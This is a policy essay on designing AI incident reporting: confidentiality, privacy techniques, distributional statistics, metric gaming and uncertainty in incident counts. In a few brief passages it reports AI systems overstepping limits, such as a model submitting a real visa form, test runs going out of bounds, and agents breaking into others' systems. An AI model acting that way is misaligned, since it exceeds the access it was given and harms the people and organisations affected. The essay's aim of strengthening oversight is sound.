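Some safety information is known only to individuals, who may withhold it if they expect punishment. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed a fatal crash, but the airline shared the lesson only internally, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. That December, a TWA flight descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

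The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but soon decided that pilots would trust it more if somebody else received the reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The briefing and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the process:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report. A strip at the top carries the person's name and contact details.
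2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They forward reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix it.
4. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may phone the reporter with questions.
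5. NASA returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
6. After a final check, the coded report enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, the pilot can seek a waiver of penalties by using the strip to prove that he or she reported it in time. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, and it says NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

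Workers seem to trust NASA's reporting system, which received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By then NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

These totals would make poor compliance indicators. Reporting is voluntary, and under 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also removes company names, so nobody can use the database to compare airlines. In another presentation, NASA (2021) states that ASRS is not an accountability or enforcement system. Because NASA destroys the originals, outsiders could not check the totals against them.

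In an AI version, reporters would also be easier to identify. A pilot's report is one of more than 100,000 a year, while an engineer at a frontier developer might be one of six people who could have seen a particular failure. Colleagues could guess the engineer's name even if it were deleted. The body that received the reports could protect engineers better by waiting until it had several similar ones, then publishing the shared lesson without the individual stories, but urgent warnings could not wait that long.

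### Calculating a figure without seeing the data

Some checks require information that the company should not have. For example, testing whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which candidates belong to that minority. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such data without explicit and freely given consent, and candidates can hardly consent freely when they fear they won't get the job if they refuse.

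Secure multiparty computation can avoid this problem by letting several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. *Co-designing for Compliance* describes such a system, which He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) designed with InfoJobs, a Spanish employment platform.

In their design, an independent third party asks candidates for the sensitive information after they know whether they got the job. It splits each answer into two numbers by adding a random number to it, giving the sum to the company and keeping the negative of the random number. It then deletes the original answer. In this simplified example, 1 means that a candidate belongs to the group and 0 that the candidate does not:

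| Candidate | True answer | Company's number | Third party's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 58 | −57 |
| B | 0 | 23 | −23 |
| C | 1 | 91 | −90 |
| Total | 2 | 172 | −170 |

Neither party can tell from its own column who belongs to the group. Each adds up its column, and the two totals together give the right answer, 172 − 170 = 2. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the parties can't learn anything even from the size of a number. These systems can also multiply and compare hidden values, which lets the parties calculate how often the tool selects members of each group. Candidates who decline to answer get a dummy value, so the company can't tell who declined.

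He and colleagues ran the calculation on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates in about 46 minutes, which is fast enough for routine monitoring. But they tested only the software, not the whole arrangement. InfoJobs simulated the third party itself, and the test used only age and gender, which candidates had already given to the platform. The test therefore doesn't show how many candidates would tell an outside body their ethnicity or religion. If people who felt badly treated were less willing to answer, the result would be biased no matter how good the encryption was.

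The design also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and do not collude. If they combined their columns, they could read every answer. The bigger worry for compliance is that the protocol also protects false data. An employer could record rejected women as having withdrawn, and the software would calculate a result that made its hiring look fairer than it was. An auditor could catch this by comparing a random sample of the employer's entries with its original hiring files. This check need not reveal anyone's ethnicity.

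The same technique can combine figures from rival organisations. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure pay gaps across employers without seeing any one employer's data. AI developers could likewise calculate an industry total of near misses without sharing their own numbers with each other. However, the total would be worthless if one of them knowingly entered a false zero.

### Hiding small numbers

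Multiparty computation hides the inputs to a calculation, but the published result can still reveal private information. If only one woman over 60 applied for a job, a published success rate for women over 60 reveals whether she got it.

The usual precaution is to publish totals for large groups and suppress small cells, meaning that officials leave out any count below a threshold such as five. Suppose a regulator publishes how many chatbot users companies referred to the police:

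| Region | Referrals |
|---|---|
| North | 41 |
| South | 37 |
| East | Fewer than 5 |
| Total | 80 |

Anyone can work out the hidden figure, because 80 − 41 − 37 = 2. In a small region, neighbours may know who the two people are. The regulator could also hide the South's figure, so that readers would know only that the two regions had 39 referrals between them. But if the police in the South later publish their own count of 37, readers can again work out the other region's figure. Updates create the same risk, since subtracting the total for the first 11 months from the yearly total gives the figure for December.

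A regulator that relies on suppression must therefore check each new table against everything it and others have published, but it can't know what others will publish later. In *Centering Policy and Practice*, Cummings and Sarathy (2024) consider the protection that suppression and rounding provide too narrow, partly for this reason.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what a published figure can reveal about any one person, whatever else readers know. It works by adding random noise. Let d and d′ be two sets of records that differ in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that turns records into a published figure. Cummings and Sarathy give the standard definition, which must hold for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

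Pr[M(d) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy protection. The number δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and it can be zero for a simple count. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result is more than 1.65 times as likely with a person's record as without it. If a reader thought there was a 50% chance that someone was in the data, the published figure could raise that to at most 62%.

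If each person adds at most one to a count, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε makes the published count ε-differentially private. The distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2 times its scale, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8.

| True count | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Range that contains 95% of published figures |
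|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | −3 to 9 |
| 30 | 9% | 24 to 36 |
| 300 | 0.9% | 294 to 306 |
| 3,000 | 0.09% | 2,994 to 3,006 |

The noise makes the count of 3 unreliable. The published figure has an 11% chance of being below zero, and changing negative figures to zero would make small counts too high on average. If incidents doubled from three to six, readers could not tell from the published figures, because the difference between two noisy figures has a standard deviation of 4.

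Differential privacy suits large counts of users far better than counts of AI incidents. The noise it adds would hardly change OpenAI's tens of thousands of child-exploitation reports, and even a count of 200 police referrals would remain usable. Breaking those referrals down by region or age would produce counts small enough for the noise to distort, yet people in small groups most need protection. Gary Howarth, a scientist at NIST, notes that small groups stand out more and may need more noise.

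**Repeated appearances.** *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that methods often assume one record per person, although people can contribute many. OpenAI, for instance, may send several child-exploitation reports about the same user. If one user can account for up to ten reports, the noise must be ten times as large, with a standard deviation of about 28. If the regulator doesn't increase it, the limit of 1.65 for that user becomes e^5, or about 148, which is hardly any protection.

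The alternative is to cap the number of reports counted per user. Suppose 100 users have one report each and ten users have ten each, for a total of 200. A cap of two would reduce the noise but also cut the count to 120. A company that introduced a cap without disclosing it would appear to have 40% fewer reports.

Adding noise to a published count gives companies another way to game it. A company that added the noise itself could draw it five times and publish the lowest result, which would understate the true count by about three on average. The regulator should draw the noise, or at least be able to check that the company drew it only once. It should also limit how often anyone publishes the same count with fresh noise, because readers can average the versions to get closer to the true count.

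Differential privacy does not protect the underlying records. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023 draft, finalised by NIST in 2025) warns that a leak of the raw data completely cancels the guarantee. A company that publishes statistics protected this way still needs deletion dates and restricted access for the log behind them.

### Whether companies should be anonymous

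California and New York require "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents in their yearly reports. Aggregation protects individuals well when the totals cover thousands of people. But MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* named only five developers as targets of the 2025 version of New York's bill: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

Suppose a state publishes a count of three incidents for the year. A developer that reported two of them knows that a rival reported the third. If the state adds that one incident involved a break-in at another company during a test, anyone who followed the news will know which developer it was. But without such details, readers learn almost nothing from the published count.

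Differential privacy could in principle hide a company, because the unit it protects need not be an individual, as O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* explains. But if one developer might account for up to 20 incidents, the noise at ε = 0.5 would have a standard deviation of about 57, so the count published by a state with ten incidents a year would be mostly noise.

No method can hide five companies in a useful total, so governments have to decide whether to hide companies at all. People can lose a job, a relationship or their physical safety when private facts about them are exposed. Companies don't have private lives in this sense, and the public has a stronger claim to know how they behave. Cummings and Sarathy describe research on protecting facts about whole institutions, such as a hospital's death rate, which a patient would want to know when choosing a hospital.

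Some secrecy still has decent arguments behind it. A detailed report could help attackers or reveal a trade secret. Companies may also report less if each report leads to bad headlines, which may make unfair comparisons. Tesla made a similar complaint about crash counts, but that is a reason to publish better information about exposure and detection rather than to remove the names.

The best compromise is probably to treat serious incidents and near misses differently. Developers have a legal duty to report serious incidents, so a state could name the company once the company has fixed the flaw, and use penalties to discourage companies from hiding incidents. Near misses are easier to conceal and more useful for learning, so confidentiality makes more sense for them. Officials would still have to protect employees, because a company's name and an exact date may be enough to identify the team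 responsible.

### When deletion prevents a check

The main objection to all these safeguards is that privacy can block scrutiny, even when nobody intends it to. This happened when South Wales Police used face recognition that almost immediately deleted every face it did not match to a watchlist.

Edward Bridges, who said the police force's cameras had scanned him in December 2017 and March 2018, challenged the use of the system in court. The lower court considered the intrusion on his privacy very limited, partly because the system discarded his data immediately, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the impact on him was negligible.

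It hurt them on equality. British public bodies must consider whether their policies could disadvantage people by race or sex, and face recognition can be less accurate for some groups. A police officer reviewed 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias. Of these alerts, 124 were false matches of men and 84 were false matches of women. But these figures do not show whether the system was more likely to misidentify a woman than a man, because nobody knew how many of each had walked past. Two invented crowds give opposite answers:

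| People who passed the camera | False alerts per 10,000 men | False alerts per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 men and 20,000 women | 25 | 42 |
| 20,000 men and 50,000 women | 62 | 17 |

The police argued that they could not have this information because the system deleted it to protect privacy. The court accepted that, but held that the software might still be biased and that somebody needed to test it. Another way to check for bias was unavailable because the manufacturer, for reasons of commercial secrecy, would not release details of the faces it had used to train the software. The court called this understandable but ruled that it did not excuse the police from their own duty. Bridges won on this ground and two others.

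The police already had the alerts and lacked only the make-up of the crowd, which they could have estimated without keeping every face. A random sample of 1,000 faces would have shown the share of women to within about three percentage points, and the police could have deleted the sample after counting. They could also have tested the software on volunteers, which would not have exposed any passers-by.

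AI developers could do the same with users' conversations, keeping those that a detector flags and a small random sample of the rest. This would show how often the detector wrongly flags different groups. It would be much worse at finding rare incidents the detector missed, because a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any given incident.

### Giving different people different access

Where the records still exist, a regulator can protect privacy and still allow scrutiny by giving different people different levels of access. The public could see the number of incidents, their severity and their causes. Approved researchers could study individual cases with the names removed. Investigators could see the names when they need to interview someone, and the system would log each time they looked.

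Researchers and auditors could analyse the records in a secure room, either a physical room or a locked-down computer system. They could not copy the records, and someone would check their results for personal details before the results left the room. But whoever checks the results can also remove embarrassing ones. Anthropic had this power over METR's November assessment. A regulator or an independent body should therefore run the room and record everything it removes.

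New York's law has no comparable provision for incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts these reports from the state's public records law, along with developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The exemption covers each report in full, however harmless its contents, and the section sets no end date. It still applies if the state's AI office, which is within the Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), passes a report to another agency.

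Despite the secrecy, the office may share reports with other government agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It must take reasonable precautions so that only authorised staff can see reports on internal use.

The section gives researchers and independent auditors no way to read the reports, even in a secure room. They will get only the yearly summary, so they cannot check whether a developer described an incident fairly. The section does not stop developers from publishing their own reports, so the only full accounts the public sees may be the ones companies choose to release.

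## Reporting distributions instead of totals and averages

New York and California could make their yearly summaries far more useful, without naming anyone, by showing how incidents were distributed. In distributional reporting, a regulator publishes the spread of values instead of one total or average. The spread can be across cases or companies, for example by severity, delay or firm size, or across people, to show which groups bear the harms and burdens.

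In this invented example, a state counts 40 incidents in each of two years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 40 | 40 |
| Minor | 36 | 28 |
| Serious | 4 | 12 |
| Affecting only adults | 36 | 24 |
| Affecting children | 4 | 16 |

Serious incidents tripled, but the total shows no change. The split by age adds information because harm could move from adults to children while the mix of minor and serious incidents stayed the same. Neither split explains why the figures changed. If four times as many children used AI products in the second year, the risk to each child may not have risen.

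### Two companies with the same average

Averages can hide just as much. Suppose two companies each receive ten data requests from researchers and answer them in 30 days on average. Company A takes 30 days for every request. Company B takes 5 days for nine requests and 255 days for the other, which also averages 30 days ((9 × 5 + 255)/10 = 30).

Most researchers would rather deal with Company B, whose median time (the middle value) is 5 days. But the researcher who waited 255 days may have run out of funding, and the company may have stalled that request because it was the most awkward. With both the median and the longest wait, a regulator would know where to start asking questions.

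A threshold would make Company B look worse. If the law required an answer within 30 days, A would score 100% and B 90%. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, warns that thresholds can penalise organisations that perform exceptionally well apart from a few failures. Thresholds also give organisations that beat the target a reason to slow down. Company B could take 30 days over each of its nine quick answers and still score 90%.

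### Requests that are still waiting

Both averages leave out unanswered requests, because these have no answering time. If each company also had five unanswered requests, three of them 300 days old and two 10 days old, both averages would still be 30 days. Company B could have lowered its average from 30 days to 5 by never answering the slow request.

Scotland's hospital statistics also left out large numbers of patients who were waiting for treatment, according to Bevan and Hamblin (2009) in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*.

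Counting every open request as a failure would be unfair, since two of them are only ten days old. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use a Kaplan–Meier curve, which here would estimate the share of requests still waiting after any number of days:

1. For each waiting time at which the company answered a request, count all the requests that had been open at least that long, including those still pending.
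2. Work out what share of them remained unanswered after that day.
3. Multiply this share by the shares for all earlier answering times.

For Company A, three of the 13 requests that had been open for 30 days remained unanswered, so the share still waiting is 3/13, or 23%. The two recent requests drop out of the calculation on day 10 because nobody knows yet how long they will take. For Company B, six of the 15 requests that had been open for 5 days remained unanswered, or 40%. Three of the four that had been open for 255 days remained unanswered, so the share falls to 40% × 3/4, or 30%.

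| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, answered requests only | 30 days | 30 days |
| Median time, answered requests only | 30 days | 5 days |
| Answered by day 5, pending requests included | 0% | 60% |
| Answered by day 30, pending requests included | 77% | 60% |
| Answered by day 255, pending requests included | 77% | 70% |

The curve shows that a substantial share of requests to both companies go unanswered for most of a year. It is reliable only if recent requests fare much like older ones. A company could also distort it by persuading researchers to withdraw their requests, so a regulator should count withdrawn requests as unanswered.

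### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

A distribution can also reveal gaming. From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes. In 2002 the target became part of the government's published star ratings, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad rating. Bevan and Hood report that some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but that even the worst managed nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03.

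In some services, the number of calls jumped at a recorded response time of eight minutes and dropped sharply just afterwards. If staff had recorded times honestly, the number should have tailed off fairly smoothly around that point. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found evidence that about a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes.

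In the test Bevan and Hamblin describe, the commission fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. For example, if the trend predicted 400 calls, give or take 60, and the service had recorded 150, some of the missing calls had probably been recorded at 8:00 or less. In most of the services with a significant break, the actual number fell outside the trend's 95% prediction interval.

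The false entries explain only part of the improvement. The commission estimated that the largest corrections improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999.

A chart of response times also cannot show whether ambulance services chose a convenient definition of an emergency. The share of emergency calls that services put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. The chart cannot show who had to wait, either. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more patients within eight minutes. Separate figures for town and country would have shown the effect on rural patients.

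The practice continued after it was exposed. Wiltshire's service was one of the worst offenders in the commission's investigation. Auditors later found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

### Later tests in emergency departments

*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) looked for similar patterns in four hospitals. From 2009, New Zealand's emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within six hours. One test used the last digit of the recorded stay. Among stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should be exactly 360 minutes, but at one hospital the share reached 24%.

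Another test measured the height of the spike just before the deadline:

height = a − (b + c)/2

Here a is the percentage of admitted patients who left the department in the last 15 minutes before the deadline, and b and c are the percentages for the 15 minutes before and the 15 minutes after that period. If these are 9%, 4% and 2%, the spike is 6 percentage points high. By 2012 the spike was about 4 points at three of the hospitals and over 8 at the fourth. Staff at all four described "clock-stopping", or recording patients as having left while they were still in the department.

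One hospital also improved its score at the other end of the distribution. In 2012 it recorded 24% of its emergency patients as staying less than 15 minutes. Family doctors had referred many of these patients, and the hospital sent them straight to a short-stay unit. Including them in the total made the 95% target easier to reach. An AI company could do the same by counting automated downloads of public data as access requests answered within seconds.

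A spike can also come from real work. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, analysed 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments under the four-hour target. They found a very large spike just before four hours, but the last digits of the recorded times suggested that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. The spike came mostly from staff hurrying. They estimate that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and cut their deaths within 30 days by 14%. These estimates depend on a model of what waits would have looked like without the target, because no systematic data exist from before it. Hospitals also seem to have admitted some patients only to meet the target.

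Careless recording is a third explanation. One English ambulance service had a spike at every full minute because its staff often rounded the times they entered by hand. Bunching is therefore a good reason to inspect the original records, but it does not prove that anyone falsified them.

### What to look for in a 72-hour deadline

New York and Illinois will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A regulator could plot how many hours each report took. If many took 70 or 71 hours and almost none took 73, the chart would resemble the ambulance pattern. But lawyers often use all the time a deadline allows, so an honest company could produce the same chart.

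The company cannot easily falsify when a report arrives, because the regulator can record that. The company has much more control over when the 72 hours start, which depends largely on when it concludes that an incident has occurred. Suppose an automatic alert flags a model's behaviour on 1 March, an engineer confirms the problem on 4 March, a committee declares an incident on 20 March and the company reports it on 22 March. The company has taken 21, 18 or 2 days to report, depending on which of the first three dates is used as the start.

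A regulator should therefore ask for all these dates and look for:

- long gaps between the first alert and the company's decision that an incident occurred
- decision times that someone entered or changed afterwards
- reports that arrived just before the deadline and later needed major corrections.

Statistical tests will be of little use at first, because a state might receive ten incident reports a year, while an ambulance service answers thousands of calls. If seven of the ten reports arrived in the last six hours, the regulator would learn more by interviewing the people who wrote them than from a test.

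European regulators will have to plot reporting times separately for each deadline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules for high-risk systems allow two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. A single chart would mix on-time reports of one kind of incident with late reports of another.

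### Breakdowns that others have proposed

Officials can publish a breakdown only if someone has collected the data for it. California's incident form has to cover only a few basic facts, so officials will struggle to compare incidents by severity or affected group unless they add questions.

The most detailed international proposal comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps 29 of 88 possible questions from four existing schemes. Seven are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) aims to align its monitoring with the OECD's work where possible, but Sidhu and colleagues find considerable differences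 between the two.

| Information | OECD framework | European Commission's template |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and harm | Five levels from "hazard" to "disaster", seven types of harm | Types of harm, with an attempt to quantify severity |
| Cause | Six categories, including human error and failure to act | Open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause |
| Dates | First known occurrence (optional) | Start, end and detection |
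| People affected | Eight groups, including children and workers (optional) | Users |

Neither scheme would let a regulator check whether companies were slower to report harm to children than harm to businesses. The OECD form lists these groups but has no field for when the company discovered the incident. The Commission's template includes that date, but users are the only group it covers. The OECD's groups also don't distinguish people by sex, ethnicity or disability, so they would not reveal many kinds of discrimination.

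*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates causes into factors in the system, such as its training data, factors in its surroundings, such as its tools, and errors, such as misreading a request. One incident can have several causes. For example, in the case of Anthropic's visa applications, a practice page failed to load and a model used a real form instead. The counts in a table of causes may therefore add up to more than the number of incidents, and officials should explain this beside the table.

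Knowing how companies discover their incidents would also help. *FLARE-AI* (2026) includes this among the fields it uses to compare existing report forms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a developer learns of nearly all its incidents from outsiders, its own monitoring is probably poor.

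Regulators could break down audits by the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe. They could also separate random audits from targeted ones, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend.

### Objections and a fixed template

Detailed breakdowns produce cells with very few incidents, which officials may have to suppress to protect privacy. Combining the OECD's five severity levels, six categories of cause and eight affected groups in one table would create 240 cells, nearly all of them empty in a state with ten incidents. Three separate tables would have a total of 19 cells. Separate tables could not show whether the most serious incidents affected children, but officials could combine them later if the number of incidents grew.

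The cost of reporting is a weaker objection if each company fills in one form and the regulator calculates the breakdowns. Some answers, such as the number of people harmed, are hard to give at first. Sidhu and colleagues would leave some of these for follow-up reports and have companies mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. These labels also prevent a blank field from being read as zero.

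The most serious objection is that more figures give companies more to choose from. If a company publishes 20 breakdowns in a year when nothing really changed, about ten will look better than the year before by chance, and the company can mention only those in its press release. The best remedy is for the regulator to set a template before the year begins, with the same tables in the same order for every company. The European Commission took a step in this direction in November 2025, when it published a set of fields for reporting incidents with systemic-risk models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

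A first template could be short:

| Subject | Figures to publish every year |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Number by severity, cause, affected group and method of discovery |
| Reporting delay | Median and longest delay for each severity level, from the first alert and from the company's decision |
| Researchers' requests | Share answered after 30, 90 and 365 days, with pending requests included |
| Audits | Number by assurance level and method of selection |

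The delays should be split by severity because people can meet a time target by handling less severe cases first. England began setting targets for hospital waiting times in 2000. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, hospitals met them partly by treating the patients who had waited longest ahead of those with more urgent needs.

The mismatches in the platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act showed that a template does not guarantee honest figures. Companies will also know in advance what the regulator will publish, and Bevan and Hood argue that specifying a measure completely almost invites gaming. They recommend keeping some of the monitoring uncertain. For example, drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on or what speed triggers it. An AI regulator could likewise publish its tables in advance but keep secret which patterns would lead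 to an inspection.

Distributions may also have less influence than a simple score. Three English ambulance services met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, before the star ratings, and 26 of 31 did so in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland, which did not rank their services publicly, still averaged below 60%. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that performance measures work when they are easy for the public to understand and threaten the reputation of poor performers. Few people will read four tables about AI incidents, so a regulator may also need a headline figure. It should choose that figure in advance too, and print the distribution beneath it.

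## Reporting uncertainty with the counts

Suppose a state reports four serious incidents for the year. Even if every company was honest, that figure can mislead in three ways. The same level of danger could by chance have produced two incidents or seven, companies may have missed some incidents, and two careful officials might disagree about whether an event met the legal definition. A confidence interval, the standard way of stating doubt about a number, covers only chance. A regulator that prints one beside the count without mentioning missed incidents or unclear definitions may make the figure look more certain than it is.

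### How much a zero can rule out

The invented regulator from the first section reported no incidents. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a year with none is e^−λ, where λ is the expected count. That chance falls to 5% when λ is 3.0, so at 95% confidence a count of zero is compatible with an expected count of up to about three.

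Medical researchers use the same arithmetic, which they call the "rule of three". If none of the n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. When a trial reports no cases, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The limit of three assumes that every incident gets reported. If companies report only one in five, a count of zero still limits the expected number of reports to three, but the limit on expected incidents is 15. If they report one in twenty, the limit on incidents is 60. *Missing data as data* similarly notes that finding no burglaries is much stronger evidence when 99% of a city's people have answered than when 10% have.

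The "one in five" figure is usually a guess. A regulator could replace part of the guess with a measurement by having an auditor plant harmless test incidents in a company's systems. If the company's monitoring found 12 of 20, its estimated detection rate would be about 60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%. The test would not show whether the company reports what it detects.

Reporting delays also make recent counts too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a correction from epidemiology that raises the latest figures based on an estimate of how long reports usually take. If only 40% of incidents are normally reported within three months, four reports for the last quarter suggest about ten incidents.

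### Four incidents against nine

Suppose one company had four incidents and another had nine, with equal exposure and complete reporting. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, a paper on neurological diseases, explains how to calculate an exact confidence interval for such counts. For the first company, the lower end is the expected count at which there would be a 2.5% chance of four or more incidents. The upper end is the expected count at which there would be a 2.5% chance of four or fewer.

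| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 |

These intervals split the 5% between both ends. On that convention the limit for a zero would be 3.7 instead of 3.0.

The intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether two counts differ, so a direct test is better. If the companies were equally dangerous, each of the 13 incidents would be equally likely to happen at either one, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 9 would occur about 27% of the time. These counts therefore do not establish that one company is safer. If the pattern continued for three years, the totals of 12 and 27 would be much better evidence, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, but by then both companies would probably have replaced the models involved.

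A complete count of four incidents is exact for the past year. It still needs an interval when it is used to compare companies or predict next year, because those uses depend on the underlying danger, which the count only estimates.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, and often they aren't. If a single flaw caused seven of the nine incidents, the company had three separate problems, and an interval calculated from nine incidents is too narrow. This is another reason to count episodes as well as events.

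### What to divide by

Companies seldom have equal exposure, so a fair comparison needs a rate. In this invented example, the companies' ranking depends on the rate's denominator. An agent hour is an hour in which an AI agent works on its own.

| Incidents per | Company A (4 incidents) | Company B (9 incidents) | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million users | 4/20 = 0.20 | 9/90 = 0.10 | B |
| Billion queries | 4/2 = 2.0 | 9/3 = 3.0 | A |
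| Million agent hours | 4/1 = 4.0 | 9/6 = 1.5 | B |
| Model | 4/2 = 2.0 | 9/3 = 3.0 | A |

Both companies could truthfully advertise the lower incident rate, although chance could explain all four differences.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that analysts should decide how to measure exposure when they define a rate, rather than correct for it afterwards. The best denominator is the one closest to the number of opportunities for the harm. For chatbots that encourage self-harm, this might be users or conversations. For agents that break into other people's systems, agent hours are better, because a million short questions about recipes create almost no opportunity for a break-in. The number of models is a poor measure of exposure, since one model may have a thousand users and another a billion.

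For incidents during testing, the natural denominator is the number of test runs. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, 21% of the 43 runs went out of bounds, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

A larger denominator also narrows the interval. Four incidents in one million agent hours and 40 in ten million are the same rate, but the interval is 1.1 to 10.2 per million hours for the first and 2.9 to 5.4 for the second.

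Outsiders rarely have these denominators. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator usually holds the best exposure data and has the greatest interest in the result. Their example is the robotaxi company Waymo, whose researchers compared its crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. No public crash database would have allowed that comparison. Lin and colleagues would still let operators do such work, provided they disclose their definitions and methods so that others can repeat it. A regulator could go further and fix the denominator for each type of incident before the year begins, then audit it as carefully as the incident count. Otherwise a company could lower its rate by leaving idle agents running to inflate the denominator.

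Public incident databases can't fill the gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts don't estimate how common incidents are or how risky a vendor is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, describes two opposing biases in comparisons of media-based counts with AI use. As use grows, public attention leads to more reports, but journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine.

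### Estimating what nobody reported

A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many are on neither. Suppose companies reported 20 incidents to a state, journalists documented 15, and six appear on both lists. The journalists found six of the state's 20 incidents, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all incidents, their 15 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 50:

total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

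The two lists contain 29 different incidents, so about 21 are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough. A standard correction for small numbers lowers it to 47, with an approximate 95% interval from 27 to 67, although the true total can't be below the 29 incidents already known. The estimate also depends heavily on matching incidents across the two lists correctly. If officials missed two of the six matches because the lists described the same incidents differently, their estimate would be 75. Where states publish only anonymised totals, the state office would have to do the matching, because outsiders will find it nearly impossible.

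Public health researchers use the method on much larger lists. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared 70,063 injuries in one register with 44,075 in another, and found 31,189 in both. The simple formula gives about 16,000 injuries missing from both registers. The study estimated 13,522 after accounting for workers' age, sex and country of birth. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, a closer parallel to incident reporting, matched official death records for 2015 with The Counted, a news-based list. The official records had attributed only about 45% of the matched deaths to law enforcement.

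The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. AI incidents probably break this assumption, because journalists and regulators are both more likely to notice a spectacular failure than an obscure one. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 20 of them spectacular. Each list includes 80% of the spectacular incidents and 10% of the rest, so each has 24 incidents, and on average 13.6 appear on both. The formula then gives 24 × 24 / 13.6, or about 42, less than half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answer, but only if officials could tell them apart.

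Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If journalists ignored incidents that the state was already handling, the overlap would be too small. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built from media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

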